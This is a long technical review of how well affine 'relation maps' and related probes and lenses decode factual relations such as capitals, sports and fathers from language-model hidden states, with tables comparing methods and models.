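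The layer matters too. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the best edits always came from layer 11 or earlier. The best layer was 1 for the languages of countries, 3 for capitals and 11 for past tenses. Rohweder and colleagues looked for the highest faithfulness instead, and found that layer 17 of OLMo-3-7B, about halfway through the model, was best for 15 of the 28 relations. The results differ partly because edits usually stop working at an earlier layer than predictions do.

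Faithfulness typically rises through the early layers, as the model adds facts to the subject vector, and later falls. For the sports that athletes play, it falls after layer 17 of GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it falls because the model erases facts about the subject to predict the next word. Their evidence is that faithfulness keeps rising when the sport directly follows a name such as "Lionel Messi".

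This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the shortened prompt the model predicts the sport from the token "Messi" itself. By the last layer, the subject vector and the output state are the same vector, so a map that changes nothing is perfectly faithful.

In the full prompt, "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the method must fail by the last layer. Later tokens get information from "Messi" only through its hidden state at earlier layers. Changing that state after the last layer cannot affect the prediction, so the Jacobian is zero and the map returns the same constant for every athlete. Some fall in faithfulness is therefore inevitable, even if the hidden state still contains the sport. An abrupt fall as early as layer 17 suggests that GPT-J has finished extracting the sport from the subject by then, but not necessarily that it has erased it.

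Valer and colleagues' probes avoid this problem because they do not use derivatives. In the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes matched the model's exact probabilities less closely than in earlier layers, but they predicted its top answers about as well. At least for properties of sentences, then, the information can remain in linear form until late in the model.

### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also apply relation maps to the hidden states at every layer for every token in a text and decode the results into words, a technique they call the attribute lens. One of their examples is the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", about the former US senator. The map for sports gives a high score to basketball, which Bradley played, and the map for universities gives a high score to Princeton, where he studied, although the prompt mentions neither sports nor universities.

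The experiment with repeated falsehoods, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, tested this lens. A second, equally large set of prompts states the falsehood once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". The table shows how often the true object ranked first, or among the first three, in GPT-J's predictions and in the output of the lens at the last mention of the subject.

| Prompt | GPT-J, first | GPT-J, first three | Lens, first | Lens, first three |
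|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | 2% | 41% | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 25% | 63% | 78% |

The true objects that the lens recovers are not always well hidden. GPT-J still ranked the true object among its first three choices in 41% of the prompts with repeated falsehoods. The lens's success rates of 54% and 63% are also close to the 59% that the maps averaged across relations on ordinary prompts, which suggests that the misleading text did little damage to the facts in the subject vector. But a failure of the lens is hard to interpret, because the fact may be missing from the hidden state or the relation may have a poor map. The map for CEOs, for example, is so poor that the lens would be nearly useless even on an ordinary prompt.

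### Similar relations with very different scores

Some of the widest differences are between relations with the same kind of subject. In OLMo-3-7B, the maps from countries score 100% for languages, 92% for largest cities and 88% for capitals, but only 40% for currencies. The maps from people score 95% for sports, 92% for native languages and 71% for occupations, but 7% for either parent.

The kind of object does not determine how well a map works either. Capitals and company headquarters are both cities, but their maps score 88% and 54%. CEOs, fathers and the secret identities of superheroes are all personal names, and the map for superheroes reaches 50%. Having a different object for each subject is also not enough for a map to work well. Nearly all capitals and fathers in the dataset belong to only one subject, as do the bands that singers lead, for which the map scores 86% on a sample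 of 21.

GPT-J correctly named the fathers of about 206 people, but the map of Hernandez and colleagues reproduced only 7% of these correct answers, so the model's lack of knowledge cannot explain the map's worst scores.

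## When a map fails, is the model or the test to blame?

GPT-J can correctly name many of the fathers that its relation map gets wrong, but another affine map might still get them right. The averaging method might have missed a good map, or the scoring might have made a good one look bad. One remedy is to train a map on as many facts as possible instead of estimating it from eight. But a map with enough free parameters can fit any facts it is trained on, so success must be defined carefully.

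### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

To see why an affine map can fit even shuffled facts perfectly, take n subjects with vectors s₁ to sₙ. The vectors are affinely independent if the n − 1 differences s₂ − s₁, …, sₙ − s₁ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. At most d vectors can be linearly independent in d dimensions, so n can be at most d + 1. Now pick any targets o₁ to oₙ. A linear map can send linearly independent vectors anywhere, so some matrix W satisfies

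W(sᵢ − s₁) = oᵢ − o₁ for every i from 2 to n.

With b = o₁ − Ws₁, it follows that Wsᵢ + b = oᵢ for all n subjects, whatever the targets are.

Every relation in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset has far fewer facts than GPT-J's hidden states have dimensions. So as long as a relation's subject vectors are affinely independent, some affine map fits all of its listed facts perfectly, even where the Jacobian method produces no useful map.

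Two subjects in one dimension illustrate the problem. If subjects at s = 1 and s = 2 have objects at 5 and 3, the line 7 − 2s fits both pairs exactly. For a third subject at s = 3, the line predicts an object at 1. We can tell whether the line describes the relation only by checking that prediction.

Splitting a relation into groups never worsens the fit on the training pairs. Suppose the best single map leaves a total error E on those pairs. Two groups could each use a copy of that map and leave the same error, so the best two maps are at least as good. This holds for any split, even an alphabetical one. But splitting can worsen predictions on unseen subjects, because each map has fewer examples to learn from. With 800 training pairs split into four equal groups, each map gets 200. If a split still predicts unseen subjects better than one map does, and better than random groups of the same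 sizes, that is evidence that the groups differ.

### Control tasks

Researchers who train probes face the same problem. A probe might read parts of speech from hidden states with high accuracy because the hidden states contain them, or because the probe has learned the task itself. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

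They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could also memorise nearly all the random labels. Even the linear probe got 71% of them right. Limiting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10, so that it could use only ten directions, lowered its accuracy on the real task only slightly and made memorising harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's success reflects the model.

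Memorising helps in this experiment because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which returns the stored label for a word it has seen and the most common label for any other word. If we test a relation map only on new subjects, a memoriser has no stored answers for them and always gives the most common object. The map therefore has to beat the majority baseline, which is the share of subjects that have the most common object.

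Testing on new subjects also avoids a weakness of control tasks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the same probes were applied to a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends both on the probe and on how easily it can distinguish words using the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect between two layers of ELMo. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to recover from the first.

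### Training maps on hundreds of facts

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trains an affine map for each relation on 80% of the subjects and tests it on the other 20%. The map predicts the unembedding of the object's first token directly from the subject's hidden state, whereas the map of Hernandez and colleagues predicts the model's final hidden state. Training maximises the cosine between the output and this unembedding, so only the direction of the output matters. Minimising squared distance instead made the outputs shrink towards zero.

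Limiting the matrix to rank 512 does not rule out memorising. About 354 of the dataset's 442 films are in the training set, and a map of rank 353 can already send 354 affinely independent vectors to arbitrary targets. The evidence against memorising comes from the films in the test set.

The researchers used the language model Claude to compile data on 42 relations and 4,610 entities. They tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Their main measure is mean reciprocal rank. Each test subject scores 1 if the correct token ranks first in the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on. For example, three answers ranked 1, 2 and 4 would average 0.58, even though only one ranked first. The table shows averages over the five models.

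| Subjects | Entities | Relations | Reciprocal rank, input embeddings | Reciprocal rank, best layer | Correct token first, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 1,312 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 328 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 442 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

These scores compare the map's output with the true object rather than the model's answer, so they don't measure faithfulness. The map is marked wrong when the model itself cannot name a film's producer, or when the map gives a second correct answer, such as another of a person's occupations. But choosing the best layer by its score on the test subjects slightly inflates the results.

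A second test used T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts in the database Wikidata. It included only facts for which the model ranked the first token of the correct answer among its top three predictions. Across three models, the maps ranked that token first for 53% to 55% of subjects, against a majority baseline of 14% to 18%. The maps could hardly have reached 100%, because the models themselves rank some of these answers second or third.

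Trained maps generalise to new subjects, but far better for some relations than for others. On T-REx, the map for Llama-3.1-8B was right for 86% of subjects when the relation was languages spoken, 57% for citizenship, 42% for genre and 35% for place of birth. The relations ranked in the same order for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, with scores at most five points lower. In the first dataset, the maps for Qwen3-14B were more accurate on people's gender and country of birth than on their religion and occupation.

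Neither test includes the relations with the worst maps. The researchers asked for the names of fathers and mothers when compiling the data on people, but these are not among the seven relations they probed. CEOs are missing too. The closest relation is a company's main founder, for which the study reports no separate score. Films have the lowest average score, and several of their relations, such as director, producer and screenwriter, have people as objects. This might mean that people's names are hard to predict with an affine map, but the low average could also be due to films having fewer training subjects than companies or buildings.

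Part of the shortfall may come from how models split names into tokens. The researchers also trained a small one-layer transformer on all 42 relations until it could complete 99.4% of a sample of the facts. They then fitted affine maps to its embeddings, averaged over each subject's tokens, and tested them on subjects left out of the fitting. The maps found 71% of the objects. In a similar experiment with one token for every entity, they found over 97%. A map can therefore miss almost a third of the facts even when the model can complete nearly all of them, partly because of tokenisation. It is not known how much tokenisation contributes to the shortfall in large models.

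### Matching the model's probabilities

The probe of Valer and colleagues does not need true answers at all. They choose a question, such as what tense a sentence is in, and a small set of possible answers. The model's probabilities for these answers, when it receives the question, are the target p. The probe sees only the hidden state f(s) of the sentence without the question, and computes its own probabilities:

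q(y | s) = exp(w_y · f(s) + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y′ · f(s) + b_y′)

Each possible answer y has its own weights w_y and constant b_y, and the sum runs over all the answers. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), averaged over sentences. The divergence is zero only if the probe gives exactly the model's probabilities. This is a stricter requirement than faithfulness, which requires only that the top answer be the same.

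Valer and colleagues tested four properties of sentences on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 8,000 to 10,000 sentences for each and keeping 20% for testing. As a control, they trained the same probe after shuffling which sentence goes with which probabilities. The table gives results for the middle layers. The F1 score measures how well the probe reproduces the model's top answers, with 1 a perfect match.

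| Property | Possible answers | Llama, F1 | Llama, F1 after shuffling | Llama, KL divergence | Gemma, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.02 | over 0.90 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| True or false | 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

A linear probe can also match a model's mistakes. Llama was no better at telling facts from opinions than always choosing the more common label, but the probe still reproduced most of Llama's answers.

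Maps estimated from derivatives came close to the probe only for truth, where they were slightly worse in Llama and slightly better in Gemma. For tense in Llama, the derivative method found no good map even though the probe works very well, which is direct evidence that the method can miss linear structure.

The comparison is uneven, though. The derivative method used five sentences per map, while the probe trained on thousands. The two methods also needed different prompts, and some of those for the derivative method changed the models' answers. Llama then tended to answer "False" when asked about opinions, and Gemma favoured "Arabic" and "Swahili" when asked about languages. In these two cases the map seemed to match the model well, but mainly because the model kept giving the same answers. The scaling factor β may also have been too low. In four of the eight combinations of model and property,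 the best value was 5, the largest that Valer and colleagues tried, so a larger one might have been better.

The probe's advantage seems more likely to come from thousands of training examples than from matching probabilities. Valer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on thousands of examples, using only Llama's top answers, and its F1 scores were within 0.03 of the probe's on all four properties. The classifier's probabilities were much less accurate, with a KL divergence of 0.76 for tense, compared with 0.02 for the probe.

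The wording of the question also affects the result. As in the tests of relation maps, each wording had its own probe. On Llama, the probes for the language of a sentence had F1 scores of 0.98 when the question was in English, 0.97 in Chinese, 0.95 in Spanish and 0.90 in Italian. On Gemma, the scores were 0.62 in English, 0.65 in Chinese, and 0.51 in both Spanish and Italian. But the wording of questions about truth made almost no difference at Gemma's middle layer, where the scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.92.

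A probe can also succeed trivially if the model gives nearly the same answer to everything. Valer and colleagues check for this with a collapse score:

1 − H(average of p) + average of H(p)

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 0 when one answer is certain to 1 when all are equally likely. Suppose there are two possible answers. If the model is certain of one for half the sentences and certain of the other for the rest, each p has entropy 0 but the average of p has entropy 1, so the collapse score is 0. If the model always gives the same answer with certainty, both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. The score is also 1 if the model gives both answers equal probability every time. Gemma scored 0.91 on facts and opinions. Even the shuffled probe had a KL divergence of only 0.16 there, so a low divergence for that question means little.

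### Scores that are too high or too low

Scoring relation maps has similar traps. Rohweder and colleagues first measured a faithfulness of 100% for the birth years and election years of US presidents. The tokeniser of OLMo-3-7B splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". Only the first token counts, so the map and the model agreed on every president by producing a space. When Rohweder and colleagues moved the space to the end of the prompt, the scores fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. Even these figures are generous, because a map that produces "174" has found the decade but not the year. The two errors would also have lowered the study's main result, a correlation between faithfulness and a separate measure of what the model associates with each subject, from 0.74 to 0.42.

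The map from people to their universities has a similar problem. Its faithfulness in the same model is 59%, but OLMo outputs the token "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map that always outputs that token would also score 59%. The score is therefore not evidence that the map distinguishes one person's university from another's.

A dominant object can have the same effect even when every object has a distinctive first token. Merullo and colleagues dropped the relation between landmarks and continents from their analysis because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. If the models' answers have roughly the same distribution, always answering "Antarctica" would score about 74%, which is higher than the map for GPT-J (56%) and only about 18 points lower than the map for OLMo (92%).

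Other quirks of tokens can lower or raise the score. Rohweder and colleagues compared first tokens with the true answer for 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city. The output "Delhi" counted as wrong for India because the expected token was "New". "Sao" was wrong for Brazil's largest city because the dataset spells it "São". But a bare "N" counted as correct for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. These errors roughly cancelled out in the overall scores.

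A map may also fail because the subject vector represents a different entity. The dataset lists Barry Sobel as an actor, but Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo's hidden state for the name gave high ranks to "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. For Rolf Thommessen, another actor, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for whistleblowing work. The star "rho01 Cnc" brought up "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC is also a technique for controlling machine tools. With eight examples in the prompt, the model may still answer "actor" for Sobel by following the pattern of the examples. A map that has only the subject vector would then miss the answer even if the relation is linear. Rohweder and colleagues recommend that future studies score complete answers and check which entity a model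 associates with each name.

Tuning on the test subjects raises scores, especially for relations with few subjects. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and β for each relation and reported the best. If a map had an 80% chance of being right about any country, whatever the settings, the best of 36 independent tries on 24 countries would average about 95%. With a 7% chance and 991 people, the best would average about 9%. The real effect is smaller in both cases, because the 36 combinations tend to succeed or fail on the same subjects. Still, a high score on 24 countries is much less certain than a low score on 991 people.

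### Which failures look real

The averaged map does not describe how the model finds the names of fathers, mothers and CEOs, and these failures are the hardest to blame on the test. Tuning and shared first tokens can only have raised the scores for these relations. The dataset has 968 different fathers, but their names start with only 400 different tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so the map often has to get only the first name right. Edits based on GPT-J's maps usually failed too, with success rates of 28% for fathers, 39% for mothers and 31% for CEOs.

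A single affine map might still represent these relations. Trained maps have been the main way to recover structure that the derivatives miss, but they are hard to train when nearly every subject has a different object, because most of the fathers in a test set would never have appeared in training. The probe of Valer and colleagues could not represent those fathers at all, since it needs separate weights for each answer. A map into the space of hidden states could in principle produce a name absent from training. The ridge regression maps in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* are of this kind, and they also did worse for fathers and CEOs than for landmarks and stars. That is evidence that the failure is not just a product of the test, but a better map may still exist.

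Place of birth is a more moderate case. A map trained on other people's birthplaces finds only 30% to 35% of birthplaces in the two Llama models, even though the test excludes facts that the models do not rank highly. Having too few training examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the models' errors and the splitting of names into tokens could account for some of it.

For several other relations, the evidence conflicts. For constellations, ridge regression gave much better results than derivatives, but on a different measure, and the model associates some star names with something else. The map for currencies is not very faithful, though edits to GPT-J nearly always succeed. A wrong scale does not obviously explain this, because when Rohweder and colleagues tested ten countries, they got one currency right with β = 3 and none with β = 5 or 10. For company headquarters and the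 makers of products, faithfulness is more than twice as high in OLMo as in GPT-J. These relations could be more linear in the newer model, or different tuning could explain the rise.

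## Does the map depend on the kind of subject?

The type of subject alone cannot explain why some maps fail. In OLMo-3-7B, the maps for sports and for fathers both start from the vectors of people, but the sports map is 95% faithful and the father map only 7%. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that a map works when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent, before the prompt names any relation. A footballer's vector may make football prominent, but not the name of the player's father. On this view, whether a linear map can decode the answer depends largely on what the subject's vector contains, and less on the relation. Testing this requires a way to read a subject's vector without naming a relation.

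### The Jacobian lens

Rohweder and colleagues adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. An older technique, the logit lens, decodes a middle-layer hidden state directly, which works only if the middle layers use the same directions for the same words as the last layer. The Jacobian lens first converts the hidden state with a matrix:

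J = mean of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(hidden state at position t)

The mean runs over 1,000 prompts, the positions t in each prompt, and every position t′ from t onwards, giving one matrix J per layer. Multiplying a hidden state by J and decoding the result produces a ranking of all tokens. Because J averages over many texts, it should reflect the general effect of a hidden state rather than its role in one sentence. For example, when Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens gave high ranks to "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The lens can only list single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

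A relation map also averages Jacobians, but it uses prompts that state one relation, and it adds a constant. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout through a version of Stein's lemma. In its simplest form, the lemma concerns vectors s that follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ. For a smooth function F with Jacobian J(s),

Cov(F(s), s) = E[J(s)] Σ

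The least-squares fit of F has the matrix Cov(F(s), s) Σ⁻¹. If s is normally distributed, this matrix equals the averaged Jacobian, even if F is nonlinear. The two can differ otherwise, for instance when people and countries form separate clusters. This is one reason to average over subjects of a single type.

### From the Jacobian lens to the entity lens

The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues does average over a single type. It uses the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the subject's name in place of the braces. For Russia, the procedure has four steps:

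1. Choose reference entities of the same type, such as Spain and Italy, and put each into the neutral prompt.
2. For each reference i, take the Jacobian Jᵢ of the final state at the end of the prompt with respect to the reference's subject vector.
3. Multiply Russia's subject vector s by each Jᵢ and average the results.
4. Decode the average into a ranking of all tokens, and look up the rank of the model's own answer to a question such as what the capital of Russia is.

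A relation's score is the negated median of log₁₀(rank) over its subjects, so higher is better. Capitals score −0.85 (a rank of about 7), fathers −3.71 (about 5,100) and CEOs −4.50 (about 32,000). The lens has no constant term, so multiplying its output by β would not change any rank, and there is no β to tune. Rohweder and colleagues also use layer 17 for every relation.

The lens comes in two versions, where sᵢ is the subject vector of reference i:

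non-contrastive: mean of Jᵢs

contrastive: mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The contrastive version subtracts what the subject has in common with the references. For Russia, it should demote "Europe", which also fits Spain and Italy, and promote "vodka" and "Kremlin".

The subtraction can also remove the answer. Suppose a French person's vector contributes 6 points to the token "French", while French reference people contribute an average of 5 and non-French ones an average of 1. The contrastive lens gives "French" a score of 1 with French references and 5 with non-French ones. The non-contrastive lens gives it 6 in both cases.

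Rohweder and colleagues measured this effect on 61 people whose native language is French, using four sets of eight reference people. The table shows the median rank of "French" (lower is better).

| Reference people | Contrastive lens | Non-contrastive lens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 non-French | 47 | 64 |
| 8 from other relations | 102 | 70 |
| 4 French, 4 non-French | 115 | 82 |
| 8 French | 665 | 55 |

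The effect reversed for 23 people with other native languages. The contrastive lens worked best with the French references, where the model's answer had a median rank of about 6, and worst with the non-French ones, where the median rank was about 93. So no set of references is neutral for every question. Rohweder and colleagues prefer the non-contrastive version for this reason, although their main result uses the contrastive one.

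### How well the lens predicts faithfulness

Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the contrastive score has a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when Rohweder and colleagues left out each type of subject in turn, so no single type is responsible for the trend. This includes people, who are the subjects of eleven relations. Common answers do not explain the trend either, since the model's average log probability for the answer tokens after ten generic openings was almost unrelated to faithfulness (−0.11). However, relations with very few or very many possible objects depart from the trend.

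The correlation varies between models:

| Model | Contrastive lens | Non-contrastive lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The differences between the two versions of the entity lens are within the margin of error for every model. The plain logit lens predicts faithfulness better than either version in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J, and about equally well in Mistral 7B. This is compatible with the main claim, because the logit lens is also applied to the subject vector without any relation, but it shows that the Jacobians are not always necessary. The Jacobians are more consistent across models, since the logit lens is nearly useless for OLMo and misleading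 for Pythia.

The correlation also depends on the neutral prompt, and ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across eight prompts for Qwen3 8B. Most of this spread seems to come from the position of the subject's name rather than the wording. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the four prompts that begin with the name, and between 0.66 and 0.73 for the four that put anything before it. Adding a line break before "{} is known for" raised it from 0.34 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues had noticed that subject vectors at the very start of a text were unusually large, and they used the line break for four of the seven models. They started trying other prompts because the first result for Qwen3 8B was low, so its figure in the table may be somewhat optimistic.

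### Salience

Rohweder and colleagues favour salience as the explanation, meaning how readily a subject evokes the answer. To check this, they had OLMo continue "{} is best known for" and "Here are some facts about {}. First," for 90 tokens each, for every subject, and recorded how often a distinctive word from the true object appeared. The table shows some of the results.

| Relation | Object appears in free text | Object in the lens's top five | Faithfulness |
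|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 96% | 71% | 89% |
| Athlete's sport | 69% | 36% | 95% |
| Star's constellation | 48% | 6% | 47% |
| Country's capital | 29% | 42% | 88% |
| Country's largest city | 21% | 42% | 92% |
| Country's currency | 20% | 3% | 40% |
| Person's father | 11% | 1% | 7% |

Over 14 relations, the first two measures have a rank correlation of 0.57. The published figures also allow a comparison without the lens, between appearing in free text and faithfulness. Their rank correlation over the same relations is about 0.70.

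That second comparison matters because the lens and the relation map both multiply the same subject vectors by averaged Jacobians of the same model. The lens might therefore predict where the Jacobian method works rather than where a relation is linear. Constellations may be an example, since ridge regression gave better results than derivatives for them and the lens also does poorly on them. Free text does not involve Jacobians, so a shared flaw in the method cannot explain its correlation with faithfulness.

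The largest-city relation is an exception to the pattern. Its map is faithful for 92% of countries, but OLMo mentions the largest city in free text for only 21%. Evidently, a fact can be easy to decode even if it isn't what a model writes first. Rohweder and colleagues note that a first name may clearly encode a gender without being "known for" it.

A further experiment tests whether the lens can replace part of the relation map. A map's output is the sum of a constant, called the anchor, and a subject term, which varies with the subject. Rohweder and colleagues kept each relation's anchor but replaced the subject term with the output of the non-contrastive lens. The table shows how many of the resulting objects were correct. The countries tested are the 22 whose capital is not their largest city.

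| Relation | Subjects | Full relation map | Anchor + lens | Anchor + another subject's lens | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For athletes, Jacobians from a prompt that mentions neither sports nor positions work almost as well as those from the relation's own prompt. For countries, Jacobians from such a neutral prompt lose much of the information, perhaps because a country is associated with several cities and the prompt does not favour the right one. The father and mother relations would have been a harder test because the answers to both are people's names, but even their own maps almost never produce the right name.

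If salience explains why a map works, then within a relation the map should work best for the subjects that evoke their answers most strongly. The evidence for this is weak. Rohweder and colleagues compared the rank that the lens gives each answer with the rank that the relation map gives it. The correlation within a relation ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24, and was lowest for people's universities and occupations. They blame the data, in particular ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens such as "University". These problems are real, but a trend across relations need not hold within them, because some other property of a relation could make its answers both salient and linearly decodable.

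The main result is thus correlational, and the relation matters more to it than "without the relation" suggests. Rohweder and colleagues estimate the lens without the relation, but they score it by looking up the answer to a question about that relation. The same person's vector can score well on questions about sports and badly on questions about fathers. How strongly a subject evokes its object predicts faithfulness, and that strength depends on both the subject and the relation.

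### Does a relation split by type of subject?

A single relation could need different maps for different types of subject. For example, a company's headquarters might require one map for banks and another for carmakers. One could test this on a language model by fitting a map for each type and comparing these maps with a single map for all types on unseen subjects. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trains separate maps for the countries of films, people and companies, but reports no map trained on all of them together.

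*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* comes closest to testing this. For the relation between products and their makers, it fitted separate maps for automotive products and for software and technology products. On products left out of the fitting, the gain in cosine was higher than the single map's by 0.018 for automotive products and 0.009 for software and technology products, averaged over four models. These improvements are very small next to the total gain of 0.92 for this relation. The study also grouped the products using lists of companies, which are the relation's objects. A map fitted only on carmakers' products can improve its cosine just by shifting its constant towards carmakers in general, without distinguishing one carmaker from another.

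The same study found that the single map helps some subjects much more than others, especially for the headquarters, product maker, mother and father relations. It sorted the test subjects by how much the map improved their cosine, then compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Any variation among subjects would produce such a gap, so the gap does not show that the two quarters contain different types of subject.

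Work on word vectors provides stronger evidence for splitting a relation, though for a different task. In *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014) studied the "is a" relation in Chinese, which links "carpenter" to "laborer" and "goldfish" to "fish". The offsets between the word vectors formed clusters, with animals separate from occupations. Unlike the knowledge graph methods that only cluster offsets, Fu and colleagues also fitted a full matrix to each cluster. On their development data, several matrices identified "is a" pairs better than one, and the best result used 20 clusters for direct pairs and 5 for indirect ones. Like the knowledge graph methods, theirs needs both words of a pair to choose the cluster, so it could not find "fish" from "goldfish" alone.

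Evidence about places and dates suggests the opposite. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained affine probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news stories from the hidden states of Llama 2. A probe that works for both cities and lakes might still be the sum of two maps, one using directions in which only cities vary and the other using directions in which only lakes vary. To rule this out, they left one type of entity out of training and tested the probe on it. Their error measure for each entity is the share of entities whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

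| Dataset | Error, type included in training | Error, type left out |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| Places in the United States | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| Places in New York City | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 |

A probe trained without examples of a given type still did far better than chance on that type, so the types must share much of the map. Error increased most for songs, films and books. The probe still ordered these works well by date, which suggests that its dates were off by a roughly constant amount.

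A difference in the constant does not require two maps. Suppose that books need the map Ws + b + c and films need Ws + b. If some linear function t(s) equals 1 for books and 0 for films, then

Ws + b + c t(s)

covers both types and is still affine in s. Only a difference in the matrix might force a split. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried nonlinear probes, which could have learned a different matrix for each type. These were hardly better than the affine probes. On unseen entities, the share of variance explained rose from 0.911 to 0.926 for places in the world and fell from 0.885 to 0.884 for songs, films and books. Coordinates and dates are numbers, however, and the result may not carry over to relations whose objects are names. For those, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, also found maps that work on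 varied types of subject.

Athletes may be the best candidates for a split, because the possible positions depend on the sport. Rohweder and colleagues estimated the anchor for positions 500 times, each time from eight randomly chosen athletes, and kept the subject terms fixed. The anchors gave between 17 and 20 correct positions for the 24 test athletes when combined with the map's own subject term, and between 7 and 20 when combined with the entity lens. Anchors from groups with more soccer players tended to give fewer correct positions (a rank correlation of −0.32), plausibly because they favoured soccer positions. The correlation is modest and concerns the constant, which a single map could adjust for each sport in the way just described.

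A direct test would fit a separate map for each sport, such as soccer or baseball. Grouping by sport would be legitimate because an athlete's sport can be read from the model's vectors without knowing the position. But each sport has fewer positions than all sports together, so guessing is easier within a group. The separate maps would therefore have to beat both the single map and a rule that always picks the most common position in the athlete's sport.

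## Does a relation with many objects need many maps?

The relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues fail most often when the objects are names of people or companies. They tentatively suggest that there are too many such names for a model to encode linearly at a single layer, so the model uses a more complicated procedure, possibly spread over several layers. If so, "father of" might need many maps, perhaps one for each father. But describing a relation with one map is often equivalent to describing it with a separate direction for each object.

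### One direction per object

A map's output matters only through the scores it gives to tokens. Let u_o be the unembedding of an object o. The map gives that object the score

u_o · (Ws + b) = (Wᵀu_o) · s + u_o · b

where Wᵀ, the transpose of W, is W with its rows and columns swapped. The score is a linear function of the subject vector s, with direction Wᵀu_o and offset u_o · b. Every relation map therefore contains one direction for each object. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove a version of this for next-token predictors in general. If an affine map reproduces the model's final state in all the directions that distinguish the possible answers, then a linear probe on the subject's vector gives the model's exact relative probabilities for those answers.

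We can also go the other way. Suppose we have n objects, each with its own direction w_o and offset c_o, perhaps from n separately trained probes. Stack the unembeddings as the rows of a matrix U, the directions as the rows of V, and the offsets in a column c. A single map reproduces all n scores if UW = V and Ub = c. If the unembeddings are linearly independent, UUᵀ has an inverse, and

W = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹V

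b = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹c

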